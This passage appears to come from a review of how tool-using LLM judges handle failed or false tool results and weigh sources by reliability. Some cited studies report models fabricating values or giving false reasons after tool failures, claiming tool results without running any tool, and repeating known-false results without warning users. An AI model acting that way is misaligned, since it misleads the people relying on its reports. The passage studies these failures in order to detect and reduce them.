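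About one in ten of this judge's Python calls ended in an error. The rate was 9.6% in runs with correct verdicts and 10.6% in runs with wrong ones, so these errors seem to have had little effect on the verdicts, possibly because the judge does not need Python very much. When it chose the best of 128 solutions to each problem in a mathematics test, its choice was correct 79.0% of the time with Python and 77.4% without. Zhang and colleagues do not separate calls that returned a wrong value from other successful calls, so their figures do not measure silent failures.

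In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to score websites from the record of a separate agent clicking through them. The reward model does not call tools itself. They removed failed websites from the training data, so the model never learned to score them. When they later used the model to train a policy, they had to add fixed penalties for sites that did not build or load.

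They also varied the quality of the visits. A reward model trained on records of random clicking improved when given records from a capable agent, but one trained on the capable agent's records got worse when given random clicking. Training on poor evidence may thus make a judge more adaptable. The comparison supports this only weakly, because random clicking reveals less about a website and any judge might do worse with it.

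*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks the reliability of tools outside the judge. The system prompts GPT-5 to find or write scoring tools, and each new tool must pass a check before it joins the library. For a program, the check includes analysing the code and running it. This should catch a word counter that crashes, but it could miss one that mishandles dashes. Because the check happens before the tool goes into use, it also cannot identify which later results are unreliable.

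### When doubt earns more than belief

The following table applies the three reinforcement learning rewards to the same situations. It assumes the judge follows the required format, stays within its call limit and, for OpenRM, chooses the right search tool.

| What happens | TIR-Judge | OpenRM | AgentV-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge believes a true result and is right | 1.0 | 1.5 | +1 |
| A call fails with an error, and the judge recovers and is right | 0.1 | 1.5 | +1 |
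| The judge doubts a false result and is right | 1.0 | 1.5 | +1 |
| The judge believes a false result and is wrong | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| The judge doubts a true result and is wrong | 0 | 0 | −1 |

All three rewards favour doubting false results and believing true ones, so what the judge learns depends on how often each kind of result occurs in training.

Suppose a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts that depend entirely on one tool result. If 2% of the results are false, a judge that always believes the tool is right 98% of the time. A more sceptical judge that catches half of the false results but also rejects 2% of the true ones is right 97% of the time, so training would push it towards believing the tool. If 20% of the results are false, the sceptical judge is right 88% of the time, compared with 80% for the one that always believes the tool. With these numbers, the sceptical judge is right more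 often only when more than about 4% of results are false.

A reward for correct verdicts can therefore teach a judge to discount bad tool results, provided that the training data contains enough of them and the judge has some way to recognise them. Clean runs and curated collections contain few bad results. TIR-Judge's penalty for errors cannot make up for this, because it applies only to failures that produce an explicit error. If the penalty were applied to a search tool, it would also reduce the judge's reward whenever the service went down, which could teach the judge to avoid searching.

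A training reward can also show more precisely where a tool misled the model. *TACO* (2026) describes one for agents that use code to examine images. The method reads out the agent's answer just before a tool call and again after the agent has considered the result. Both answers follow from the same earlier reasoning, so the difference between them measures what the call and the agent's response to it contributed.

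A developer could do the same with a judge. If the judge was about to pass the poem but failed it after reading the false count of 342, the reward would penalize the tool call and the reasoning that accepted the count. A reward based only on the final verdict gives the same score to a judge that the tool misled and to one that was wrong from the start. But the judge would still need to see misleading results in training to learn about them from the more detailed reward.

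## Detecting tool calls that crashed, were cut short or returned false results

A judge needs some sign of which results are bad before it can doubt them. Ordinary software can flag many failures before the judge reads anything, with almost no extra computation. The judge can find others only by doing extra work to test its tools. For the rest, it can rely only on its own sense of what a correct result would look like.

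### Checks by the software that runs the tools

A wrapper is the software that starts each of a judge's tool calls and passes the result back to the judge. When a program ends, the wrapper receives its exit code, a number that is zero by convention if nothing went wrong. In the poem example, a nonzero code would reveal the crash on an apostrophe. If a program runs past its time limit, the wrapper stops it and can report a timeout instead of passing on an empty reply.

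The wrapper can also flag results it has shortened. If the counting program prints one line per stanza and the wrapper forwards only the first five, it can add a notice such as "output truncated: 5 of 7 lines shown" so that the judge doesn't mistake 258 for the total. A schema check, which tests whether a result has the required format, would also catch this failure if the format requires a total.

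For searches, the wrapper should distinguish "no results found" from "search did not run", because only the first can be evidence about the answer. A useful status line would include the query, the number of matches and the number of pages that failed to load.

A wrapper can also confirm that a call took place. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) found that agents reported tool results without running any tool in 0 to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. This happened largely because the test software accepted a tool request and a final answer in the same message, which ended the run before the tool could start. A judge running on such software could write that the poem has 362 words when no program had counted them.

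Status markers have a large effect on agents. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance, and made every tool call return something unusable. They counted an answer as dishonest if it stated a value that the result did not support or gave a false reason for declining to answer. When the prompt told the model to base its answer on the tool's value, 14.1% of answers to 688 questions were dishonest, but the rate varied greatly with the type of failure.

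| What the tool returned | Status in the result | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| A server error | error | 0.0% |
| A timeout | error | 0.0% |
| A result cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| An empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| A result without the required field | ok | 14.0% |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| A corrupted value, such as "#Zx!!" | ok | 23.3% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |

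Sethi and colleagues suggest that wrappers convert unmarked failures into marked ones, but they leave testing this to future work. The low rate for truncation may not apply to the poem. A truncated account record is missing its balance, so the gap is obvious, but five stanza counts still add up to a believable total.

Wrappers can also check whether values make sense. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) presents software that learns rules from an agent's fault-free runs, for example that a price is always positive or that one date never precedes another. On a set of difficult tasks, the rules flagged 79.6% of silent faults and 1.39% of good results. An earlier version that checked only the format flagged 55% of faults and 18% of good results. If 5% of results are bad, a result flagged by the learned rules has a 75% chance of being bad, compared with 14% for one flagged by the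 format check.

Detection fell to about 46% on faults modelled on real incidents. In one set of these tests, the rules caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values, such as numbers and categories, but only 6 of 27 hidden in plausible text. Panthi and Abdelfattah mention a real case in which an agent mistook a stored error page for content and wrote a confident analysis of it. A judge that searches the web works mostly with text, so value checks will help it less than they help a judge that runs code.

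The warning should also list what the model can do next. Panthi and Abdelfattah's warnings, which listed alternative tools, raised the share of faulty tasks that agents completed from 10.9% to 28.1%. In a separate comparison, warnings without the list brought no gain. A judge's wrapper could likewise suggest retrying the call or using another source, or abstaining if neither option is available.

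### Tests of the tool, the method and the input

None of these checks would catch the false count of 342, because the program runs normally and returns a plausible whole number. The judge can catch it by running the same counter on a text whose length it knows. "The gate—and then" has four words, but a program that splits text at spaces returns three. The test text must contain whatever breaks the counter, because the program would count a sentence without a dash correctly. The judge can test a search service in the same way, with a query whose answer it knows. If the service cannot find an encyclopaedia entry on Albert Einstein, the judge can conclude very little from an empty reply about Shannon.

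The judge can also expose the error by counting the words a second way. Splitting the text at spaces gave 342, while counting unbroken runs of letters and apostrophes would give 362. Since the totals disagree, at least one is wrong, and the judge can look at the places where the two methods divide the text differently. Rerunning the first program wouldn't reveal the error, because it would return 342 again.

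Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, tested repeated attempts by data-analysis agents. They altered what a tool returned but left the source table intact, for example by attaching the highest revenue to the wrong store. Across three agent frameworks and 118 tasks, this lowered the success rate by 26 to 39 percentage points. When only the first affected result was false, doing the task a second time helped, even when agents weren't told to check anything. When later results could also be false, agents sometimes checked and still gave the wrong answer. Retrying therefore suits temporary faults, but if the method or source is at fault, the agent needs a different one.

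Suppose the judge leaves out the last two stanzas when it copies the poem into its program. The program correctly counts the remaining words and returns 258. The exit code is zero, the output is complete and correctly formatted, the known-answer test passes, and a second counting method also gives 258. Every check so far supports a wrong verdict, because the error is in the text the judge gave the program.

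Gurram measured how a wrong tool input affects agents' final answers. In 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, one run of each pair had a single wrong but valid argument in its first tool call, such as Manchester instead of London. The wrong argument raised the share of wrong final answers from 52.4% to 74.5%. Where the altered call and all later ones ran without errors, the increase was 44.7 points. Three language-model judges without tools put the overall increase at only 2.5 points. They compared the final answers with task descriptions and had no correct values, so they could not detect most of the added errors.

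Checking that the judge used a tool does not solve this either. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes rules that flag an agent if it extracts data from a document without using its navigation or cross-checking tools, but an agent that uses those tools on the wrong document still passes.

The wrapper has both the text that the program received and the answer under review, so it can catch the poem failure by comparing them character by character. Saving the answer in a file for the program to open would be better, because the judge would never have to retype it. This would also prevent the crash on the apostrophe. The table below shows which checks catch each failure.

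| Check | Crash | Output cut off at 258 | False count of 342 | Correct count of a shortened copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit code | Yes | No | No | No |
| Truncation notice | No | Yes | No | No |
| Schema that requires a total | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Test sentence with a dash | No | No | Yes | No |
| Second counting method | No | No | Yes | No |
| Comparison of the input with the answer | No | No | No | Yes |

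A judge can combine several of these tests in one program that counts the test sentence, counts the poem in two ways and prints the poem's last line. This helps a judge such as TIR-Judge, which can run only three programs per example. The program should print that a test failed rather than stop with an error, because TIR-Judge's reward penalises every error.

### What models notice by reading

If the wrapper flags no problem and the judge runs no tests, the judge can still detect that a result looks wrong. Sun and colleagues studied this in 2024 by giving five models a broken calculator. The 300 problems were short sums such as 9 × (20 + 7), and the calculator's answer had a wrong digit, the wrong size or the wrong sign. The models often copied the wrong answer, and their accuracy was up to 47 points lower than without a tool. When the models reasoned step by step, a short warning that the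 tool could be wrong raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and GPT-4's from 86% to 89%.

Sun and colleagues then asked the models only to accept or reject the calculator's output, which was correct half the time. GPT-4 was right 92% of the time without any warning, and Command-R, the weakest model, was right 62% of the time. Warnings made the smaller models reject too many correct results. Models caught an error more often when more characters differed from the correct result, so a one-digit error, such as a count of 342 instead of 362, is hard to catch.

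Kraishan tested whether agents notice faults partway through a longer task. Six models worked through 24 tasks using tools for files, trading, travel bookings and similar purposes. In most runs, one tool call failed once and later calls worked normally. Kraishan excluded runs in which the planned fault never occurred, leaving 1,694. Another language model, which was not told whether there had been a fault, read the tool result and the agent's next message and judged whether the agent treated the result as a problem. Its labels matched Kraishan's in 86% of the runs that both had labelled.

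Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of loud failures, 58.8% of silent ones and 26.8% of runs in which the call had worked. An agent's complaint is therefore weak evidence when there is no error message, since it multiplies the odds that the result is false by only 58.8/26.8, or about 2.2. The three loud faults had nearly identical rates, between 91.2% and 91.6%, although they required different responses. This suggests that the agents reacted more to the error message than to the content of the result.

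Three of the models were reasoning models, which write out a long deliberation before they act, and Kraishan compared each with an ordinary instruction-following model from the same family. The reasoning models noticed failures 9.3 points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and they recovered about equally often. Three pairs are too few to generalize from, and the difference in noticing ranged from 4.0 points for DeepSeek to 16.6 for Qwen. Kraishan also counted only what the agents wrote, so an agent that ignored a bad result without saying so would be counted as missing it. Yang and colleagues, who measured whether false results reached the final answer, found that reasoning made two Qwen models less likely to adopt them.

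Agents also find it harder to recover from silent failures than from those that produce an error message. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, built a test called ToolMaze with 400 tasks, each run once normally and once with each of four types of fault. Recovery meant retrying after a temporary fault, and finding another route or sensibly giving up after a permanent one. When the prompt warned about tool failures, agents recovered from 81% of temporary faults that produced an error message, but from about 28% of silent ones. For permanent faults, the figures were 38% and about 18%. This gap was smaller partly because agents struggled to recover from permanent faults even with an error message.

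Among six models with downloadable weights, a tenfold increase in size went with a gain of 17.9 points in normal task success but only 4.9 points in recovery from faulty tool calls. Targeted training may work better than increasing model size. One such method, PALADIN, trains agents on injected tool errors.

### Which instructions help

Kraishan told two of the models to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. The share of silent failures they noticed barely changed, going from 60.6% to 59.6%. The instruction may have been too general, or it may be harder to follow in the middle of a task than when judging a single result, which is what Sun and colleagues' models did.

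More specific instructions have worked better. The warning in ToolMaze also outlined ways to recover, and it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on tasks with temporary silent faults from 6.75% to 43.25%. Sethi and colleagues required the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer, and listed the kinds of result that count as failures. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Adding an instruction to verify the result, with no status to report, reduced them only to 6.54%.

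A judge could write such a line after every tool result, and the wrapper could read it automatically. But Sethi and colleagues' benchmark contains only unusable results, so a model that always wrote FAILED would get a perfect score. The benchmark therefore can't measure how often the line would make a model reject good results. The line also wouldn't help with the count of 342, which looks like a usable answer to the question.

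### Noticing a conflict and using the result anyway

A model can notice that a result is wrong and still use it. Yang and colleagues tested 14 models as agents with false results from web search, from a second model that summarised documents, and from a code tool. The code tool's false numbers were the correct ones multiplied or divided by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and half also had the wrong sign. An error like 342 instead of 362 falls within this range. The last column of the table covers only cases where the model had answered correctly without a tool.

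| Tool | False results adopted | False results adopted when the model knew the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by another model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The four GPT models solved 85 to 94% of the arithmetic problems without a tool. When a tool returned false results for problems they had solved, they adopted 49 to 60% of those results. In a smaller search test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted roughly half of the false results.

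When two Qwen reasoning models adopted a false code result, their written reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88 to 96% of cases and contained the correct value in 64 to 73%. Yet across all the models, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated a false search or code result included a warning to the user. Yang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of three models that separated false code results from correct ones almost perfectly. At least in arithmetic, the models could repeat a false result despite having information about the error.

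For code, six models adopted 40.2% of the false numbers when they came from a tool call, but only 1.8% when the same numbers were presented as information from the user. The two conditions also differed in whether the model had tools, so the change in presentation alone may not explain the gap. There was no such drop for web search.

Instructions helped only modestly. Telling the six models to verify conflicting results with more tool calls lowered adoption from 40.2% to 30.4% for code and from 75.4% to 70.0% for search. Telling them to compare results with their own knowledge lowered adoption for search slightly further, to 67.6%, but also lowered accuracy on correct search results from 94.2% to 90.9%.

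### From agents to judges

These experiments on failing tools tested agents or general-purpose models, not tool-augmented judges. The wrapper's checks also work for judges, because an exit code or a truncation notice is equally accurate whichever model reads it. Judges probably also miss silent failures more often than failures that produce an error message, since they are the same kind of model reading the same kind of text. Sun and colleagues' accept-or-reject test is the closest to a judge's work, but a judge has to assess the tool result and the answer it is judging together.

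That difference could make judges worse at spotting false results. An agent that gets a surprising result has an obvious reason to suspect the tool. A judge is looking for mistakes in somebody else's answer, so when a tool contradicts that answer, the judge may assume the answer is wrong. But a judge usually has a shorter task than an agent and may have more opportunity to examine each result.

Silent failures also harm judges differently from agents. In Kraishan's runs, they barely changed whether agents left their files and bookings in the right state, because the agents often read the false value without acting on it. A judge's verdict depends on what it reads, so a judge that doesn't notice the false count of 342 will fail the poem.

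### Why following the tool is a poor training target by itself

Some tests count ignoring a tool's result as an error. In *ToolFailBench*, Soni (2026) gave 19 models 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Of these, 250 needed no tool. In the other 750, the model needed a tool, which returned a value chosen to conflict with what the model had probably memorised. The correct response was to use the tool's value. If a model called the tool but did not use its value, Soni labelled the response "Result-Ignore".

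The best model, Grok 4.3, used tools correctly in 86.3% of the tasks that needed them. Most of its errors came from not calling the tool. It ignored the result in only 1.7% of tasks, compared with 30.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. These errors matter because a model that answers from memory will give an outdated share price however good its tools are.

Soni built the test to diagnose failures, not to train models. If its standard were the only training reward, a judge would learn to follow tool results instead of discounting unreliable ones. Suppose a judge attempts a task four times. In three attempts it follows the tool's value, and in the fourth it doubts the value because it conflicts with memory. Only the fourth attempt goes unrewarded, so GRPO makes that response less likely. The tool is right in every such task, so the judge is never rewarded for doubting it and learns to treat a conflict with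 memory as a reason to follow the tool. A model that copied every tool value would never make the Result-Ignore error, but it would adopt every false result in Yang and colleagues' test.

Training therefore also needs conflicts in which the tool is wrong. Whether the fact can change helps indicate which side is right. A new share price should normally replace a remembered one, but Shannon's birth date is fixed, so a page that gives 1918 should count for less against a confident memory of 1916. Yang and colleagues' agents adopted false search results less often for facts that never change, but the false results still overrode more than half of the correct answers about such facts. All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to a monkey, Albert II, after reading the altered pages.

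## Weighting evidence by the reliability of its source

A judge can reject a false page about Laika because it remembers the right answer, but it can't answer many questions from memory. Suppose it doesn't know when Claude Shannon was born and finds one page that gives 1916 and another that gives 1918. Both pages load in full and read equally well. If the judge knew that the first site gets 95% of such dates right and the second 60%, it could give each page a likelihood ratio based on its site's accuracy.

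To teach a judge to weight evidence by the reliability of its source, the developer obtains a signal of how reliable each source is, shows it to the judge next to the source's page, and trains the judge to take it into account in its verdict. Most of the research is on models that answer questions from retrieved pages, not on judges.

Without such help, models give little weight to reliability. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told each model what one of 132 real, named news outlets had supposedly answered, and measured how far the model moved from its first answer. The outlets' reliability scores combined several rating projects. The models barely moved further for reliable outlets than for unreliable ones, and an outlet's popularity mattered about twice as much as its reliability. Newer and larger models were better at moving towards true numbers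 but no better at favouring reliable outlets. Simple instructions helped, such as telling the model to rate the outlet before updating its answer.

Models can often identify which sites carry authority. In *AuthorityBench*, Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) had five open models score web domains and compared the scores with PageRank, which measures how many important pages link to a site. Qwen3-32B's scores, based only on domain names, had a rank correlation of 0.75 with PageRank, where 1 would mean an identical order. So a model may be able to rank two sites when asked, yet not use that ranking when it reads their pages.

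### Where a reliability signal can come from

The type of publisher is the easiest signal to use. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) multiplied each document's relevance score by a fixed weight for its type of source. In a collection of 120 health documents, this raised the share of suitable documents among the top five results from 48% to 72%. However, low-credibility sources were labeled in the collection's metadata, and they are not labeled on the open web.

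Outside ratings are more specific, but they don't cover every source. Media Bias/Fact Check, a website run by volunteers, has reports on nearly 7,000 media organisations. Schlichtkrull (2024), in *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, used 40 sources in an experiment and found reports on 29 of them. Nine of those reports were incomplete or lacked crucial information. A judge that looks up a mathematician's birth date will probably find many pages that nobody has rated.

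A source's past record is the share of its checked claims that were true. This comes closest to the hit and false-alarm rates used in a likelihood ratio, but someone has to check the claims. The record can also mislead because fact-checkers tend to pick doubtful claims. A politician with 64 true claims out of 388 checked has a record of 16%, but may be right far more often in ordinary statements.

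Agreement with other sources needs no checking at all, since software can compare what different sites report about the same questions.

| Signal | What the developer needs | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher type | A weight for each type | The source is better or worse than others of its type |
| Outside rating | Raters who have assessed the source | The raters are biased, or the rating is out of date |
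| Past record | Claims that somebody has checked | The checked claims differ from the one at issue |
| Agreement | Several sources on the same questions | Most of the sources share an error |

### Estimating reliability without labels

Methods based on agreement rest on a circular idea that Schlichtkrull traces to a 2007 paper: a website is trustworthy if it provides true information, and information is likely to be true if trustworthy websites provide it. A computer can resolve the circle by starting with equal trust and repeatedly correcting it. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, do so as follows:

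1. Give each of the N sources a weight of 1.
2. For each question, add up the weights behind each answer and pick the answer with the highest total.
3. Calculate each source's reliability w, the share of its answers that match the winning ones. Skip the questions it does not answer.
4. Give each source the new weight v = N × w − 1, and repeat from step 2 until the weights stop changing.

When there are N possible answers, a source that matches the winning answer one time in N gets a weight of zero, because random guessing would match it just as often.

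Suppose five sites, A to E, each give birth years for Shannon and four other mathematicians. A and B are right about all five. C, D and E each get one of the other four right, a different one in each case, and their wrong years for those four all differ. For Shannon, however, all three give 1918. The weights and votes on Shannon's birth year then change like this:

| Round | Weight of A and B | Weight of C, D and E | Total for 1916 | Total for 1918 |
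|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 each | 1 each | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 each | 1 each | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 each | 0 each | 8 | 0 |

In the first round, 1918 wins by three votes to two. A and B still match the winning answer on four of the five questions, so each gets a new weight of 5 × 0.8 − 1 = 3. C, D and E match on two of five and keep a weight of 1. A and B now outweigh the other three by 6 to 3, which reverses the vote on Shannon, and the next round increases their lead.

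Hwang and colleagues give a similar case from their tests. Two of six simulated sources dated the return of a television series to November 2018, one correctly dated it to November 2017, and three had no answer. The estimated reliabilities were 0.26 and 0.32 for the two wrong sources and 0.89 for the correct one. By the formula above, the wrong date gets a total weight of 1.48 and the correct date gets 4.34.

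Another test estimated the reliability of two politicians and an X account that posts breaking news. GPT-4o-mini checked each claim against Google News results. The estimates were 0.175, 0.539 and 0.660, while fact-checks gave 0.165, 0.606 and 0.738. Google News may have returned articles about the fact-checks themselves, which would make this test easier than most.

The method suits a judge that can make only a few calls. With 1,000 simulated sources, reading only the four most reliable ones that covered the question cut the number of model calls from 1,000 to about nine, with 76.8% accuracy compared with 78.0% for reading all of them. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) describes a later method that also gave an adversarial source less weight and improved accuracy in a study of 43 questions with conflicting real web pages.

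Agreement between sources is not a good sign of reliability when most of them share their errors. In the example, the estimate could identify C, D and E as unreliable because they disagreed with each other about the other four mathematicians. If they had copied all five years from one faulty list, they would have won every vote by three to two. Their weights would rise to 4, those of A and B would fall to −1, and further rounds would not change the weights.

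A mistake can survive the weighting if several otherwise good sources share it. If all five sites agree on the other four birth years, A and B get a weight of 3 and C, D and E get a weight of 4, so the wrong year, 1918, wins by 12 to 6. Copied pages easily create such a majority, and Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) found in *EchoSpec* that search agents trained by reinforcement learning give copies as much credence as independent sources. Adding a few questions with known answers would help reveal a reversed ranking but would not catch a shared mistake about Shannon alone.

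### Showing the signal to a model

A model can be given a short text about a source's reliability. Schlichtkrull had GPT-3.5 search the web and write background checks on media sources, covering details such as ownership, funding, known biases and failed fact-checks. GPT-4 then answered questions on disputed topics from one page at a time, once with the background check and once without. Eleven researchers each compared 20 pairs of answers. They preferred the answer written with the check in 165 of the 220 comparisons and the other in 26, and they rated the answers with checks as less misleading. This happened even though the generated checks contained only about a quarter of the facts in the human-written reports.

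These were readers' preferences, not measurements of accuracy. Schlichtkrull acknowledges that the background checks draw on web pages of unknown reliability. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) later tested outlet backgrounds on a larger scale, and *MEDIAREF* (2026) offers a public store of background checks, so a judge would not have to research every site again.

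The software can also use the signal to filter pages before the model reads them. Yao and colleagues collected 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs, with ten web pages for each. A model scored each page's source from its web address alone, and only the highest-scoring pages were used to answer the question. This raised accuracy by 13 to 18 percentage points in the best setting for each of the five models. Qwen3-14B improved from 58.3% to 76.7%. Choosing pages by relevance lowered accuracy for most of the models. The benefit is probably smaller on ordinary questions, because Yao and colleagues chose subjects prone to misinformation and deliberately mixed prominent and obscure sites.

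Another small experiment found almost no benefit. In *ConflictScore* (2026), gpt-oss-20b's score on a truthfulness test rose from 85.03 to 85.19 when it assessed how trustworthy the retrieved documents were before rewriting its answers.

### Training a model to act on it

Labeling a document's credibility does not guarantee that a model will use the label. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, marked each retrieved document as having high, medium or low credibility. In one test, three quarters of the documents were fake news articles labeled "low". Adding the labels raised ChatGPT's score from 23.1% to 40.8% but lowered LLaMA-2-70B's from 43.0% to 27.9%.

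They then trained smaller models to use the labels by imitating explanations from GPT-3.5. For each of about 15,000 examples, GPT-3.5 received a question, the labelled documents and the correct answer, and wrote an explanation that took the labels into account. On the fake news test, the trained LLaMA-2-7B scored 44.2%, compared with 21.3% for the original model with labels. A control model, trained on the same questions without labels or explanations, scored 38.3% when it received labels in the test, so much of the gain on this test came from training on the task itself.

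The models were trained on credibility labels based only on how well each document matched the question, yet they could also use labels based on source reliability in the fake news test. They had learned to follow a credibility label whatever its basis. This is useful when the labels are accurate, but inaccurate labels could seriously mislead the models.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether labelling documents by credibility worked better than discarding the low-credibility ones. Their trained 7B model, given all the documents with labels, did better than other models given only the documents that remained after the low-credibility ones were removed, because some of the removed documents contained useful information.

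In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that reads a question, an answer with citations, and the retrieved documents, each with a publication time and an authority level. The judge works through up to six checks in order. The early checks test whether the answer cites relevant and independent sources, and the last tests whether an answer that faces conflicting sources weighs their authority, recency and internal consistency. The first failed check sets the score, from 1 to 6, and an answer that passes every check gets 7.

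Zhao and colleagues first fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on successful judgments by a larger one, then trained it with GRPO. The share of test answers it scored exactly right rose from 38.3% to 83.9%. Fine-tuning alone reached 54.7% and GRPO alone 73.5%.

Ordinary answers provided little training data for the later checks because they rarely reached them. One set yielded only 72 examples for the check on whether an answer attributes a disagreement to the right sources. Zhao and colleagues therefore rewrote answers and, where necessary, added documents to create the missing conflicts. With the same amount of data, a judge trained on these examples was 12.6 points more accurate than one trained on ordinary answers.

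With the judge as the reward model, the policy's average score, as measured by a different judge, rose from 2.83 to 4.19. A large part of this improvement came from basic citation. Out of 512 answers, the number that failed the first check fell from 186 to 20, while the number that passed every check rose from 25 to 50. The reward also did not cover whether the answers were true. Because the judge is given each document's authority level, it is trained to check how an answer uses that level, not to work out which sources deserve trust.

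Rewards can also affect where a model searches for evidence. *ToE* (2026) gives a fact-checking agent a bonus for finding highly reliable sources. This bonus, like OpenRM's bonus for choosing the right search tool, does not teach the agent how much to trust an unreliable source.

### Which sources models prefer, and how repetition changes this

A judge without reliability labels still reacts to source names such as "Civil Registry" or "Herald". *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) measured these reactions in 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each of the 7,440 test items contained two tables about the same person, place or organisation, which was invented so that the models could not rely on memory. The tables differed in one value, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two values.

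The sources, also invented, were government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media users with names like @GrantedMortal7505. Schuster and colleagues recorded the probability a model gave each value when the tables had no sources, then attributed the tables to two sources and measured the change. For example, if the probability of the first value rose from 50% to 60%, the preference for its source was 10 percentage points. They showed every pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second table.

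All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one marked as having none. Overall, they preferred government sources most, then newspapers, and individuals and social media users least. Eleven models preferred both government and newspapers to both individuals and social media users. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, while a source's age, gender or academic title had only weak effects.

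Models don't always favor the sources they say are more credible. Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model stated a significant preference that was the opposite of the one it showed when choosing between tables. A developer who wants to know how a judge treats sources therefore has to look at its verdicts as well as its stated preferences.

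Repetition overturned the order. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against a conflicting claim from social media, which they presented in three ways:

| How the social media claim appears | Average shift in preference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 points | All models favour social media |
| One table with both users' names | 6.2 points | Models still favour government |
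| The same user's table, shown twice | 30.0 points | All models favour social media |

Adding a second user had little effect when the table appeared only once, but repeating a table without adding any source had nearly the full effect. The models were mostly reacting to repeated text, not to the number of people behind the claim. A search that returns the same page twice could therefore affect a judge almost as much as a second source would. Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard simple repetition reduced the effect but usually did not restore the original order.

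Fine-tuning worked better. Schuster and colleagues kept one copy of Gemma-3-4B fixed as a "teacher" and trained a second copy, the "student", to match the teacher's answers even when a table appeared twice. The student minimised this quantity:

L = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first term preserves the model's original preferences, and the second penalises the student when repetition changes its answer. The student was trained on 1,500 conflicts between newspapers and individuals, then tested on government agencies and social media users, which it had not seen in training.

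Together, the training and a prompt to consider credibility reduced the effect of repeating an unsourced table by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.6 points. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for government sources over no source, which fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points. When the repeated table came from social media, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points.

This method makes a model's preferences more stable but does not make them more accurate. If the teacher model prefers the wrong kind of source, the student model will learn the same preference. Schuster and colleagues tested the method on one small model with short tables and do not know whether it works in realistic searches, where repeated claims are usually reworded.

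### Disagreements that are not about reliability

Before a judge decides which of two pages to trust, it should check whether they contradict each other. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected 458 questions, with an average of about nine search results each, and had trained annotators classify how the results related. The results agreed for 161 questions, gave different but compatible answers for 115, expressed conflicting opinions or research findings for another 115, and included outdated information for 62. Only five questions involved misinformation. The questions came from existing collections, so these shares do not describe search in general, but they suggest that misinformation causes few of the disagreements among top results.

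Each kind of disagreement calls for a different response. Pages that date Toyota's beginnings to 1933, 1937 and 1955 may refer to different company divisions or the release of its first car, so a judge need not reject any of them. A count of visitors to the International Space Station can be wrong because it is old, so the judge should prefer a newer count. When experts disagree, the judge shouldn't mark an answer down for presenting both sides. Reliability weights help most with misinformation. For example, one page in the collection gave the release date of a television season as May 30, 2017, which was the date its last episode aired.

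Models often misidentify the kind of disagreement. The best one tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified 65.3% of the questions correctly. Telling models the true category increased the share of appropriate responses by 24 points on average, and having them predict the category first increased it by 9. On questions with conflicting opinions, predicting the category first raised the share of appropriate responses from a reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 36.2% to 73.3%. On questions where the pages agreed, it lowered the model's score from 78.4% to 74.7%. A judge could classify the disagreement before it applies reliability weights.

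### Is reputation too crude a guide?

An obscure page can be right where a good outlet is wrong. Yao and colleagues note that a respected specialist blog may have a lower PageRank than a general news site, and that some official websites score poorly because few pages link to them. PageRank also roughly measures popularity, which already influences models more than reliability does. Hwang and colleagues object that reputation doesn't necessarily match reliability and is useless for judging unknown sources.

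Ratings can be biased too. Schlichtkrull warns that both the volunteers' reports and the model-generated background checks may be biased or incomplete. Schuster and colleagues think trusting institutions is generally good, but point out that interest groups can capture institutions and that members of marginalised groups may know more about some matters than an official body. They also recall a 1951 study in which American participants trusted the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* about atomic submarines. A fixed rule that ranks newspapers above individuals would get this case wrong.

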